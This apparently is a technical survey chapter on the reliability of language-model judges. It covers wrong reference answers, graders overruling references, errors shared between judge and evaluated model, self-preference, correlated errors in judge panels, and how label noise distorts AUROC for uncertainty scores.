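Some reference answers are wrong. MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversational questions, came with reference answers by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer omits a minus sign, which leads to an area of 0 and the conclusion that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, but a grader that follows the reference has to mark that answer wrong.

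Krumdick and colleagues had people edit good references so that they kept their style but reached a wrong result. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the graders' agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.69 with the good references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited ones. A subtly wrong reference was worse than none, mainly because graders followed it and rejected correct answers. In a few cases the grader detected the error in the edited reference and did not follow it. With a reference taken from a different question, kappa was 0.50, slightly higher than with none.

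A larger experiment found that graders often overrule the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the references in four question sets with wrong ones and wrote two candidate answers for each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A grader that follows its instructions should accept the answer that matches the reference it is given and reject the other. The replacements were either random (any answer of the same type from the same dataset) or plausible. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random one is Joyce John II, who never played football.

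The drop was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that followed the reference.

| Grader | Random: original → replaced | Plausible: original → replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
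| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

Half of the candidate answers match the replaced reference, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50%. According to Lee and colleagues, graders typically failed by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. To score only 36.2%, the Llama model must also have accepted at least 27% of the answers that contradicted it.

Several details suggest that the drop came from what the grader had learned in training. The drop was smaller for facts that change quickly, which models tend to be less confident about, and larger when the replacement was a famous person such as Elizabeth II. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference helped somewhat, cutting the drop on SciQ's random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66.2 points, but usually reduced the drop for plausible replacements.

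Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable graders still have the problem. That fits their comparisons of model size, but the table suggests that models trained to reason largely avoid it. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so outright failure to follow a reference is probably now rare among the strongest graders. It remains a problem for benchmarks that still use GPT-4o or small open models.

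It is also debatable whether overruling a wrong reference is a fault. On the triangle question, the grader that treats 3 as correct despite the reference produces the more accurate score. Lee and colleagues want graders to follow the reference regardless, because facts change and some datasets use fictional answers on purpose. Another reason to follow the reference is that a grader that overrules it is judging whether an answer is true instead of whether it matches the reference in meaning. Its verdicts then depend on information stored in the model, which nobody using the score can see. If people correct the bad references instead, anyone can check the corrections.

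For circularity, the dangerous case is the reverse of these experiments, where the reference is correct and the grader believes something false. Lee and colleagues included a relevant condition, in which they took questions where the grader's own answer disagreed with the original reference and used the grader's answer as the replacement reference. The grader's accuracy was nearly the same with both references. They interpret this as evidence that graders work properly when the reference agrees with them. But the original reference contradicts the grader in this condition, so if false beliefs regularly overrode correct references, accuracy should have been clearly lower with the original reference.

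Krumdick and colleagues' results agree with this. With a human reference, GPT-4o graded the questions it had got wrong at least as well as the ones it had got right. Both findings suggest that an ordinary gap in a grader's knowledge does little harm when the reference is good. A likely reason is that models are often unsure about the questions they get wrong, and an unsure grader accepts the reference. Neither experiment separately tests stable errors, which are the ones most likely to persist when the grader is given a correct reference.

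A grader with no prior belief about the answer seems to follow almost any answer it is shown. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that check the details an AI agent fills in when it calls a piece of software, such as the ID number of a rental car. No model knows such a number from training. In 257 constructed cases, they put a wrong value near the top of a list in the judge's input, and the right value either where the judge could see it or past the point where the input was cut off. When the right value was visible, all four judges told right values from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00. When it was cut off, the AUROC fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, so the judges tended to prefer the wrong value they could see to the right one they couldn't.

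In a further test, Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values and added passages from the agent's history that happened to contain them. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of the values. The fourth and largest, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted two. These passages are not reference answers in the usual sense, but the results are consistent with those from the science questions. Together they suggest that a grader weighs the text it is given against what it learned in training, and readily accepts the text when it learned little that contradicts it.

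### Checks that need no language model

Some kinds of sameness can be computed, which removes the grader's beliefs altogether.

*Symbolic algebra* handles formulas and numbers. To compare $(x-1)(x+1)$ with $x^2-1$, a program subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the result is 0, the two are equal for every value of $x$. MATH-Verify checks answers of this sort, and Chandak and colleagues consider it reliable enough to use as ground truth. But the program first has to find and parse the formula in the model's answer, so it may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected way.

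*Execution* is a way to compare queries or programs by running them. Saparina and Lapata count two database queries as the same if they return the same results. One of their examples is a request to show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, which leaves open whether the budget applies to the horror films. The two readings lead to different queries, but the results differ only if the database contains a horror film with some other budget. If it doesn't, the check counts the two queries as the same. Evaluations usually compare programs by running them on a set of test inputs, which has the same weakness.

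A program can use *canonical names* to compare answers that name people, places or organisations. It looks up both names in a database that gives each entity one identifier, then compares the identifiers. This would match "George Eliot" with "Mary Ann Evans" without relying on what a grader knows. The results depend on the quality of the database, which somebody has to maintain.

| Check | Typical false acceptance | Typical false rejection |
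|---|---|---|
| Symbolic algebra | few, if the program reads the formula correctly | right answer in a form that the program can't read |
| Running queries | different queries that happen to return the same rows | same content in a different layout |
| Running programs on tests | programs that differ only on untested inputs | several outputs are valid and the test expects one |
| Canonical names | two people or places that share a name | an alias missing from the list |

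These errors come from gaps in parsers, tests and lists, and don't depend on any language model's judgments. They can still favour one model over another, for instance if the program misreads the way one model formats its formulas. But people can find such errors by inspection and fix them permanently. The larger limitation is that none of these checks can handle an explanation written in prose.

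### Programs as a test of the judge

Programs can also be used to examine models as judges of sameness where wording is little help, because tests can settle whether two programs behave alike. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) took solutions that people had written for programming contests in C++, Java and Python. They counted two solutions to a problem as equivalent if both passed all its tests, and as non-equivalent if one passed and the other failed. Nine models were given the problem and a pair of programs and had to classify the pair as equivalent or not. The next table gives the range across language combinations for five of the models, for pairs in different languages.

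| Model | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81–85% | 87–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62–64% | 86–92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53–62% | 55–63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99–100% | 2–3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 1–2% |

The last two models label nearly every pair equivalent. On a test set with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, that gives an accuracy of about 50%, the same as random guessing would. As graders, they would pass nearly every wrong program and give every evaluated model a score close to 100%.

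These small models date from 2024, but their failure still matters for interpreting the results on mathematics. A 1.7-billion-parameter model could match final answers in MATH almost perfectly because comparing two final answers takes little work. Comparing two programs takes the same skill as writing them, since programs can compute the same thing with hardly a line in common, or differ in one line that changes the result.

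Harder problems made o4-mini, the best of the nine, a much weaker judge. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs that it accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs that it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. If a grader accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy $a$ gets a measured score of

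$$m = a\,t + (1 - a)\,f = f + a\,(t - f)$$

so the grader shrinks the gap between any two models by a factor of $t - f$. On the easiest problems, this factor is 0.775. On the hardest it is 0.209. Two models that truly solve 40% and 80% of the hardest problems would score about 42% and 50%. The grader doesn't need to share any particular belief with the models for this to happen. It only needs to find the same problems hard.

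Much as sentence encoders confuse answers that share wording, o4-mini was more likely to judge two non-equivalent programs equivalent when they were similar in structure. In one pair, both programs collected the prime factors of numbers, but only one divided out each factor after finding it, which left further factors to be found. The model recognised the shared approach but missed this difference.

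o4-mini was also inconsistent. When asked three times about each of 900 pairs, it changed its verdict on 18% of them. Sun and colleagues then examined 81 pairs that it had got wrong at least twice and gave them to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models got 24 wrong, while both newer models got 19 right. These results don't show the newer models' overall error rates, because the researchers chose pairs that o4-mini had got wrong. Switching to another grader fixed many of the errors, but on a sizeable group of pairs, models from three developers agreed with each other and disagreed with the label.

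Agreement of that kind may reflect a wrong label rather than a shared error. When Sun and colleagues inspected the disputed pairs by hand, they found 17 in which o4-mini was right and the label was wrong. In four of these, the two programs behaved differently on some input that the tests had missed. In the other 13, the problem allowed several valid outputs, so both programs could pass while printing different things. Some of the 24 pairs on which all three models were marked wrong may be among these 17.

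## Errors that the judge and the evaluated model have in common

When a judge is less accurate on the same problems as the models it evaluates, as o4-mini was with programs, the measured gap between two models shrinks but their ranking stays correct. The ranking can reverse if the judge makes the same specific mistakes as one of the models.

### From shared errors to scores

As in the section on grading, a model's judged accuracy $m$ adds the right answers that the judge accepts to the wrong ones that it accepts. With $a$ for true accuracy, $s$ for the share of right answers accepted (written $t$ there) and $f$ for the share of wrong ones accepted,

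$$m = a\,s + (1-a)\,f$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the same identity in medical terms, with $s$ as the judge's sensitivity and $1-f$ as its specificity. In one of its examples, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so $m = 0.3 + 0.6a$. Models that answer 50%, 75% and 90% of questions correctly then score 60%, 75% and only 84%, respectively.

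The value of $f$ depends on the evaluated model as well as the judge, because different models give different wrong answers. Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers from either ($s = 0.95$). Many of A's mistakes are falsehoods that the judge has also learned, so $f$ is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The judged scores are then 75.5% for A and 69.5% for B, a gap of six points, although the two models are equally accurate.

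When A and B have equal $a$ and $s$, the gap is $(1-a)(f_A - f_B)$, so false acceptance matters less as models improve. If both were right 95% of the time, the same difference in $f$ would separate them by one point. Wrongly rejecting right answers can matter more for models that good. If the judge accepted 95% of A's right answers and 90% of B's, that alone would produce a gap of almost five points.

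Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured these rates for two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge read the question and the model's reasoning, with the final letter removed, and decided without a reference answer whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge. The gaps are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

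| Subject | Right answers accepted (Gemma, Qwen) | Wrong answers accepted (Gemma, Qwen) | True gap | Judged gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.705, 0.650 | 0.363, 0.204 | +1.2 points | +9.3 points |
| Biology | 0.746, 0.988 | 0.652, 0.605 | +4.8 points | −12.7 points |

In engineering, the judge accepted far more of Gemma's wrong answers, which turned a near tie into a clear win for Gemma. In biology the order reversed, mostly because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's right answers and almost none of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, rejected the same share of Gemma 3's right answers in biology. This suggests that the cause was something in the responses, perhaps missing steps in the reasoning, rather than a gap in one judge's knowledge. Unequal error rates therefore show that a comparison is skewed, but not that a shared error skewed it. Gemma 4, a later model from the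 same family as Gemma 3, did not wrongly accept answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen at clearly different rates in any of the four subjects that Fiedler tried.

A judge's overall accuracy gives little protection against this. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, compared prompts instead of models, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer marked which responses made unsupported claims. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 overall, yet it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of the acceptable responses, depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, it found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the follow-up prompt expressed certainty than when it was neutral. With labels from another model, Mistral Large 3, the difference was only 2.3 points, which is compatible with no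 effect. No person labelled these cases, so the result doesn't establish which scorer is right.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses data from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's has answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's Helm has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. Across pairs of models, the average was 42% on the Hugging Face data, where random picks among the wrong options would agree 13% of the time, and 60% on Helm, where they would agree 33% of the time.

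Random picking underestimates how often unrelated models would agree, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one option, 20% another and 10% the last, two mistaken models with nothing else in common agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from any particular similarity between models. The cause doesn't matter for circularity, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the evaluated model accepts the wrong answer either way.

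More accurate models shared more of their errors. The regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data predicts that two models of average accuracy agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company adds seven points, sharing a base architecture adds eight, and the same increase in accuracy adds five. Choosing a judge from another developer removes some of the overlap, but not most of it.

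Kim and colleagues then used each of several strong models as a judge, with its own multiple-choice answers as the answer key and no reference to consult. A model gains a point wherever it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and loses one wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. In the invented examples below, the judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The examples use the Helm average of 60% agreement and, for the related model, the 97% that Kim and colleagues found for two closely related Llama models.

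| Evaluated model | Truly right | Lost: right where the judge is wrong | Gained: same wrong answer as the judge | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated | 600 | 40 | 96 | 656 |
| Weaker, closely related | 600 | 40 | 155 | 715 |
| Stronger, unrelated | 900 | 120 | 48 | 828 |

The real results had this pattern. Each judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, and marked down stronger ones. In the extreme case, this judge would give a perfect model 80% and an exact copy of itself 100%.

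Little of that inflation should carry over to grading against a reference, because a correct reference replaces the judge's own answer as the key. In *No Free Labels*, a human reference removed most of the graders' weakness on questions they couldn't answer. The overlap in errors does carry over, and it indicates how much damage to expect whenever a grader falls back on its own knowledge, for instance when it has no reference, overrules the one it has, or must check a detail that the reference leaves out. But the percentages are for multiple choice. A free-form question has many more possible wrong answers, so two models probably give the same one less often.

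Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to ordinary judging, because their judges read free-form answers. They first needed a measure of how alike two models are. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

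$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For independent models with average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ on the correct option, and questions with $k$ options, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

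A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would have, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models always put all their probability on one of four options and are each right 80% of the time. By chance they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, of questions. If they are both right on 72% and give the same wrong answer on another 9%, they agree on 81%, and CAPA is 0.157/0.347, or 0.45. An older measure, *error consistency*, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them only if they match. CAPA is therefore better suited to studying judges, because a judge that has learned one falsehood has no particular reason to accept a different one.

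Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions in both multiple-choice and free-form formats. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

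The effect can be large. The judge Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers correct, although the models' multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. If their free-form accuracies were no higher, the identity gives a minimum for $f$ of $(m-a)/(1-a)$, which is 51% for the small Qwen model and 33% for the Llama model. Both rates are alarmingly high, regardless of the difference between them.

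Similarity also rises with accuracy when the judge is strong, so some of the correlation was bound to appear. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, all statistically significant. They were weakest for the four judges with 32 billion parameters or more. The control isn't perfect, because it measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions while the judges marked free-form answers, and Chandak and colleagues later showed that the two formats can rank models differently. The finding is still hard to explain without some shared error, so excluding a judge from its own ranking doesn't make the ranking fair to the other models.

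### Shared errors and self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. It's easy to confuse with shared error, because in both cases the judge approves its own wrong answer. Hiding who wrote an answer, or rewording it, may remove self-preference but not shared error, because a judge that has learned a falsehood will still accept it however it is worded.

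Researchers can separate self-preference from other judging errors by changing who wrote an answer while keeping its quality the same. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and measured the probability that the judge voted for that one. They count only the amount by which the first probability exceeds the second as self-preference.

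In reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets, the new baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported. On a reading-comprehension test, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B gave 30.0% of its vote to its own losing answers, 6.5 points less than it gave to other models' losing answers. Some judges still showed a real self-preference, such as Gemma 2 9B, which favoured its own losing answers by 22.9 points on a set of open-ended requests.

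Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to uncertainty, since a judge that couldn't answer a question may also vote more or less at random. But their swap can't distinguish uncertainty from shared error. If the other model made the same mistake as the judge, a judge confident in that mistake would vote for both answers equally. Given how often wrong answers coincide, shared error probably accounts for some of the 89.6%.

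One of the reproduced methods, from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), subtracts a "gold" judgement of quality from the score that a judge gives itself. The gold judgements were majority votes by three other language models. If those three share the judge's mistake, they also rate the wrong answer highly, and the subtraction hides the mistake. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) instead compares responses of equal quality, which removes the advantage of a judge that writes better answers. It also uses model judges to establish that the responses are equally good. This cost about $78, whereas human labels would have cost an estimated $5,000 or more.

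Authorship labels can bias a judge even when it can't recognise its own style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of generated text. When the source wasn't indicated, self-preference disappeared and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Withholding the labels easily avoids this bias when answers are graded against a reference, because the grader doesn't need to know who wrote them, but shared error has no such simple fix.

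### When recognising sameness takes knowledge

Most factual mistakes can't mislead a judge that only compares meanings. For example, a judge that would itself answer "Rome" when the correct answer is "Paris" can still tell that the two answers differ. A shared mistake affects the judgment only if it is about whether two things are the same, so that the evaluated model answers wrongly because it confuses them and the judge confuses them too.

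The table has some cases where the wording alone doesn't settle the matter.

| Reference | Answer | Same? | What the judge needs to know | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hydralazine | hydroxyzine | no | one treats high blood pressure, the other allergies | false acceptance, as a misspelling |
| paracetamol | acetaminophen | yes | one drug has two names | false rejection |
| 37 °C | 98.6 °F | yes | how to convert the units | false rejection |
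| $\sqrt{x^2}$ | $x$ | no | the two differ when $x$ is negative | false acceptance |
| $\sin 2x$ | $2\sin x\cos x$ | yes | a standard identity | false rejection |

The false acceptances are the circular cases. Simplifying $\sqrt{x^2}$ to $x$ without checking the sign of $x$ is a common mistake, and a grader prone to it will accept a model's wrong answer even when given the correct reference. The false rejections lower scores, and can do so unequally if one model happens to use the same names and units as the dataset, but they don't hide a model's mistakes.

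Grouping sampled answers is more exposed to shared errors than grading is, because there is no reference answer to correct them. In the earlier example of the drug sotorasib, a model that doesn't distinguish the protein variants KRAS G12C and G12D might give each of them in five of ten answers. If the same model also groups the answers, the same confusion can lead it to treat the variants as one, so the entropy is 0 and the answers look certain. A judge that separates the variants gets an entropy of 0.69.

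When the judge has a reference answer, shared confusions probably have little effect on the overall score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, one in ten of its mistakes is a confusion of this kind, and the judge shares half of those confusions. The shared confusions then add 0.05 to $f$ and one point to the score. On a test of drug names or algebra, such confusions could make up a much larger share of the mistakes.

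Lee and colleagues tested part of this argument with their replaced references and showed that a grader's own knowledge can influence what should be a plain comparison. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o when it graded free-form answers against a gold answer that conflicted with its knowledge. It also suggests, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts in another task, that the problem may grow in newer models. Lee and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 was almost unaffected seems to be better evidence, because they measured grading directly. In both studies the grader's knowledge conflicted with the reference, so neither isolates the case where the grader follows the reference and still can't tell a wrong answer from it.

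The program comparisons by Sun and colleagues are closer to that case because they show that models get worse at judging sameness as the problems get harder, and that models from three developers can misjudge the same pairs. But people wrote those programs, so the experiment can't show whether a judge is especially likely to accept mistakes it would make itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a similar risk for models from the same family. That risk is a reasonable inference from their shared training data, but it isn't a measurement.

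A direct test would be simple to run. Researchers could collect pairs of easily confused drugs, units and formulas, and ask each model separately whether the two items in a pair are the same. They could then have each model grade answers that mistake one item for the other. If false acceptances were concentrated on the pairs that both the judge and the evaluated model confuse, that would establish the last step of the argument.

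### Panels of judges

One remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges. This works well if the judges err independently, but less well the more their errors correlate.

Record each judge's verdict on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose that these records have the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every judge and the same correlation $\rho$ for every pair. The average over $n$ judges then has a variance of

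$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

Independent judges would have $\sigma^2/n$. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. A hundred such judges would count as only 4.6, and no number of them could count as more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

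Those figures are for the main panel in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The panel's ten judges were five small open models, each with two prompts, and they chose the better of two responses. The next table compares this panel with three others.

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
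| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, judges of entailment | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, labels for e-commerce data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Ignoring the correlation can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses from one category of a benchmark and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. The result was significant in 79% of the draws when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent observations, and in 52% when they treated each pair of responses as one observation. In 28% of the draws, only the first test was significant. That share was the highest of any category, compared with 22% for questions of fact and at most 2% for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Using the question as the unit of analysis avoids this error, so the finding is a reason not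 to treat judges' votes as independent rather than a reason to avoid panels.

The three frontier judges are more worrying because they came from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, yet counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made a true mistake on 4% of the pairs, the judges would appear to err on 7.7% of the pairs with a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly change the correlation, but they checked this on the small models, which make many more mistakes than there are wrong labels.

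Adding the five small models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Weak judges make different mistakes partly because they make more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three frontier judges alone (93.3%).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests the panel most relevant to sameness of meaning. Nine models from seven families labelled pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, the same labels that semantic entropy relies on. Each pair had also been labelled by 100 people. On the main dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset of the same kind, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer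 than one such item. Half of these unanimous errors were wrong verdicts of "contradiction". A panel with that tendency would separate answers that have the same meaning, and adding similar judges wouldn't correct this.

These items are harder than most comparisons of short answers, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. Panels can also do better than this, as in *SynthAVE* (2026), where the panel outperformed every individual member even though its 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

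A majority vote among judges makes the score steadier but not less circular, because it removes nearly all of the errors that judges make independently and none of the errors they share with the evaluated model. Suppose that every judge accepts a tenth of the model's wrong answers because it has learned the same falsehood as the model, and that each judge independently accepts one in ten of the rest. A single judge then has a false acceptance rate of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A majority vote of five judges lowers the rate to 10.8%, and a larger panel can only bring it closer to 10%.

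Judges of different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two *decision models* with three ordinary language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made, each about whether or how well a text met one criterion. Decision models return probabilities over a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. The language models repeated 96.0% of the errors that one decision model, Jev, had made with the most confidence, where independence would predict 50.3%. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, they repeated 86.5%, against a predicted 47.9%.

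The Decider is a retrained Qwen language model, so its design is more like the other language models' than it appears. Some of the shared "errors" may also come from interpreting the scale differently than people do, since Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven sets with graded criteria. The errors would then be less serious, but the models would still share them. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed a decision model's least confident verdicts to a language model, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off chosen using the human labels. More expensive versions of the language models didn't help, because they repeated the same errors.

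Disagreement within a panel can still reveal mistakes when nobody knows the correct answer. If two judges give opposite verdicts on whether an answer is right, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole tests. It uses two graders' verdicts on 25 comparisons to work out every combination of accuracies they could have, and shows that at least one grader must be less than 50% accurate on some type of item. The method never raises a false alarm, provided that a valid answer key exists, but it can't detect a mistake on which all the judges agree.

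## Testing an uncertainty score with labels made by a model

A test of semantic entropy relies on judgments about sameness of meaning both for the score, which comes from the judge, and for the correctness labels, which come from the grader. The AUROC can be high because the score detects errors or because the judge and the grader make the same mistakes.

Consider again the drug sotorasib, which targets the protein variant KRAS G12C. Suppose a model answers G12C in five of ten samples and G12D in the other five, and its best answer is G12D, which is wrong.

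| Judge that groups the samples | Grader | Entropy | Label | How the test counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the variants | Rejects G12D | 0.69 | wrong | error detected |
| Merges the variants | Rejects G12D | 0 | wrong | error missed |
| Separates the variants | Accepts G12D | 0.69 | right | false alarm |
| Merges the variants | Accepts G12D | 0 | right | confident right answer |

If only the judge or only the grader confuses the variants, the result counts against the score, but if both do, a wrong answer that the score missed counts in its favour. False splits can have the same effect. Suppose the reference is "paracetamol" and the model answers "acetaminophen" half the time, including in its best answer. If the judge and the grader both fail to match the two names, the entropy is high and the grader labels the best answer "wrong", so the test records a detected error even though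 the answer was correct.

Researchers often use different models to label answers and to group them by meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues did. McCabe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the labels and an NLI model for the grouping. This prevents one model's mistakes from affecting both steps, but two models can still make the same mistake.

### What label errors do to AUROC

Santilli and colleagues worked out the effect of label errors by asking what the labelled answers really are. Let $v_+$ be the share of answers labelled right that are truly right, and $v_-$ the share of answers labelled wrong that are truly wrong. These are *predictive values*. (The paper calls them "TPR" and "TNR", which normally mean something else: the share of right answers that get the label "right", and the share of wrong answers that get the label "wrong".)

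The measured AUROC compares an answer labelled right with an answer labelled wrong. Each such pair falls into one of four cases. $A$ denotes the true AUROC.

| Answer labelled right is truly | Answer labelled wrong is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled wrong has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | $v_+v_-$ | $A$ |
| wrong | right | $(1-v_+)(1-v_-)$ | $1-A$ |
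| right | right | $v_+(1-v_-)$ | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | $(1-v_+)v_-$ | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the score: among the truly wrong answers, for example, the ones it accepts have the same spread of scores as the ones it rejects. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives an expression that simplifies to

$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(v_+ + v_- - 1)$$

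With predictive values of 0.95 and 0.90, a true AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.85, or about 0.71. The factor of 0.85 is the same for every uncertainty score tested on the same answers, so the scores' ranking by AUROC stays the same as long as the two predictive values add up to more than 1 and the test set is large enough. The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score, but the formula also holds for scores with ties, such as discrete semantic entropy, if a tie counts as half a win.

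The factor changes between models and datasets because predictive values depend on how many answers are right. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, the factor is 0.85. For a model that is right 95% of the time, more than half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and the factor falls to 0.48. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.76 on the weaker model and 0.64 on the stronger one. So even random label errors make uncertainty scores look worse as models improve. They can also change a ranking based on averages over several datasets, since differences between scores shrink most on the datasets with the noisiest labels.

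If the errors depend on the score, the last column of the table is no longer correct. Suppose four right answers have uncertainty scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four wrong ones have scores of 1.5, 4, 6 and 7. The wrong answer has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the true AUROC is 0.75. The next table shows what happens if the grader accepts one of the wrong answers.

| Score of the wrong answer accepted | Measured AUROC |
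|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.53 |
| Average of the four | 0.70 |

A grader that accepted one wrong answer, chosen at random, would produce this average, which agrees with the formula (the predictive values are 0.8 and 1). A grader that always accepts the most confident wrong answer gives 0.93 instead.

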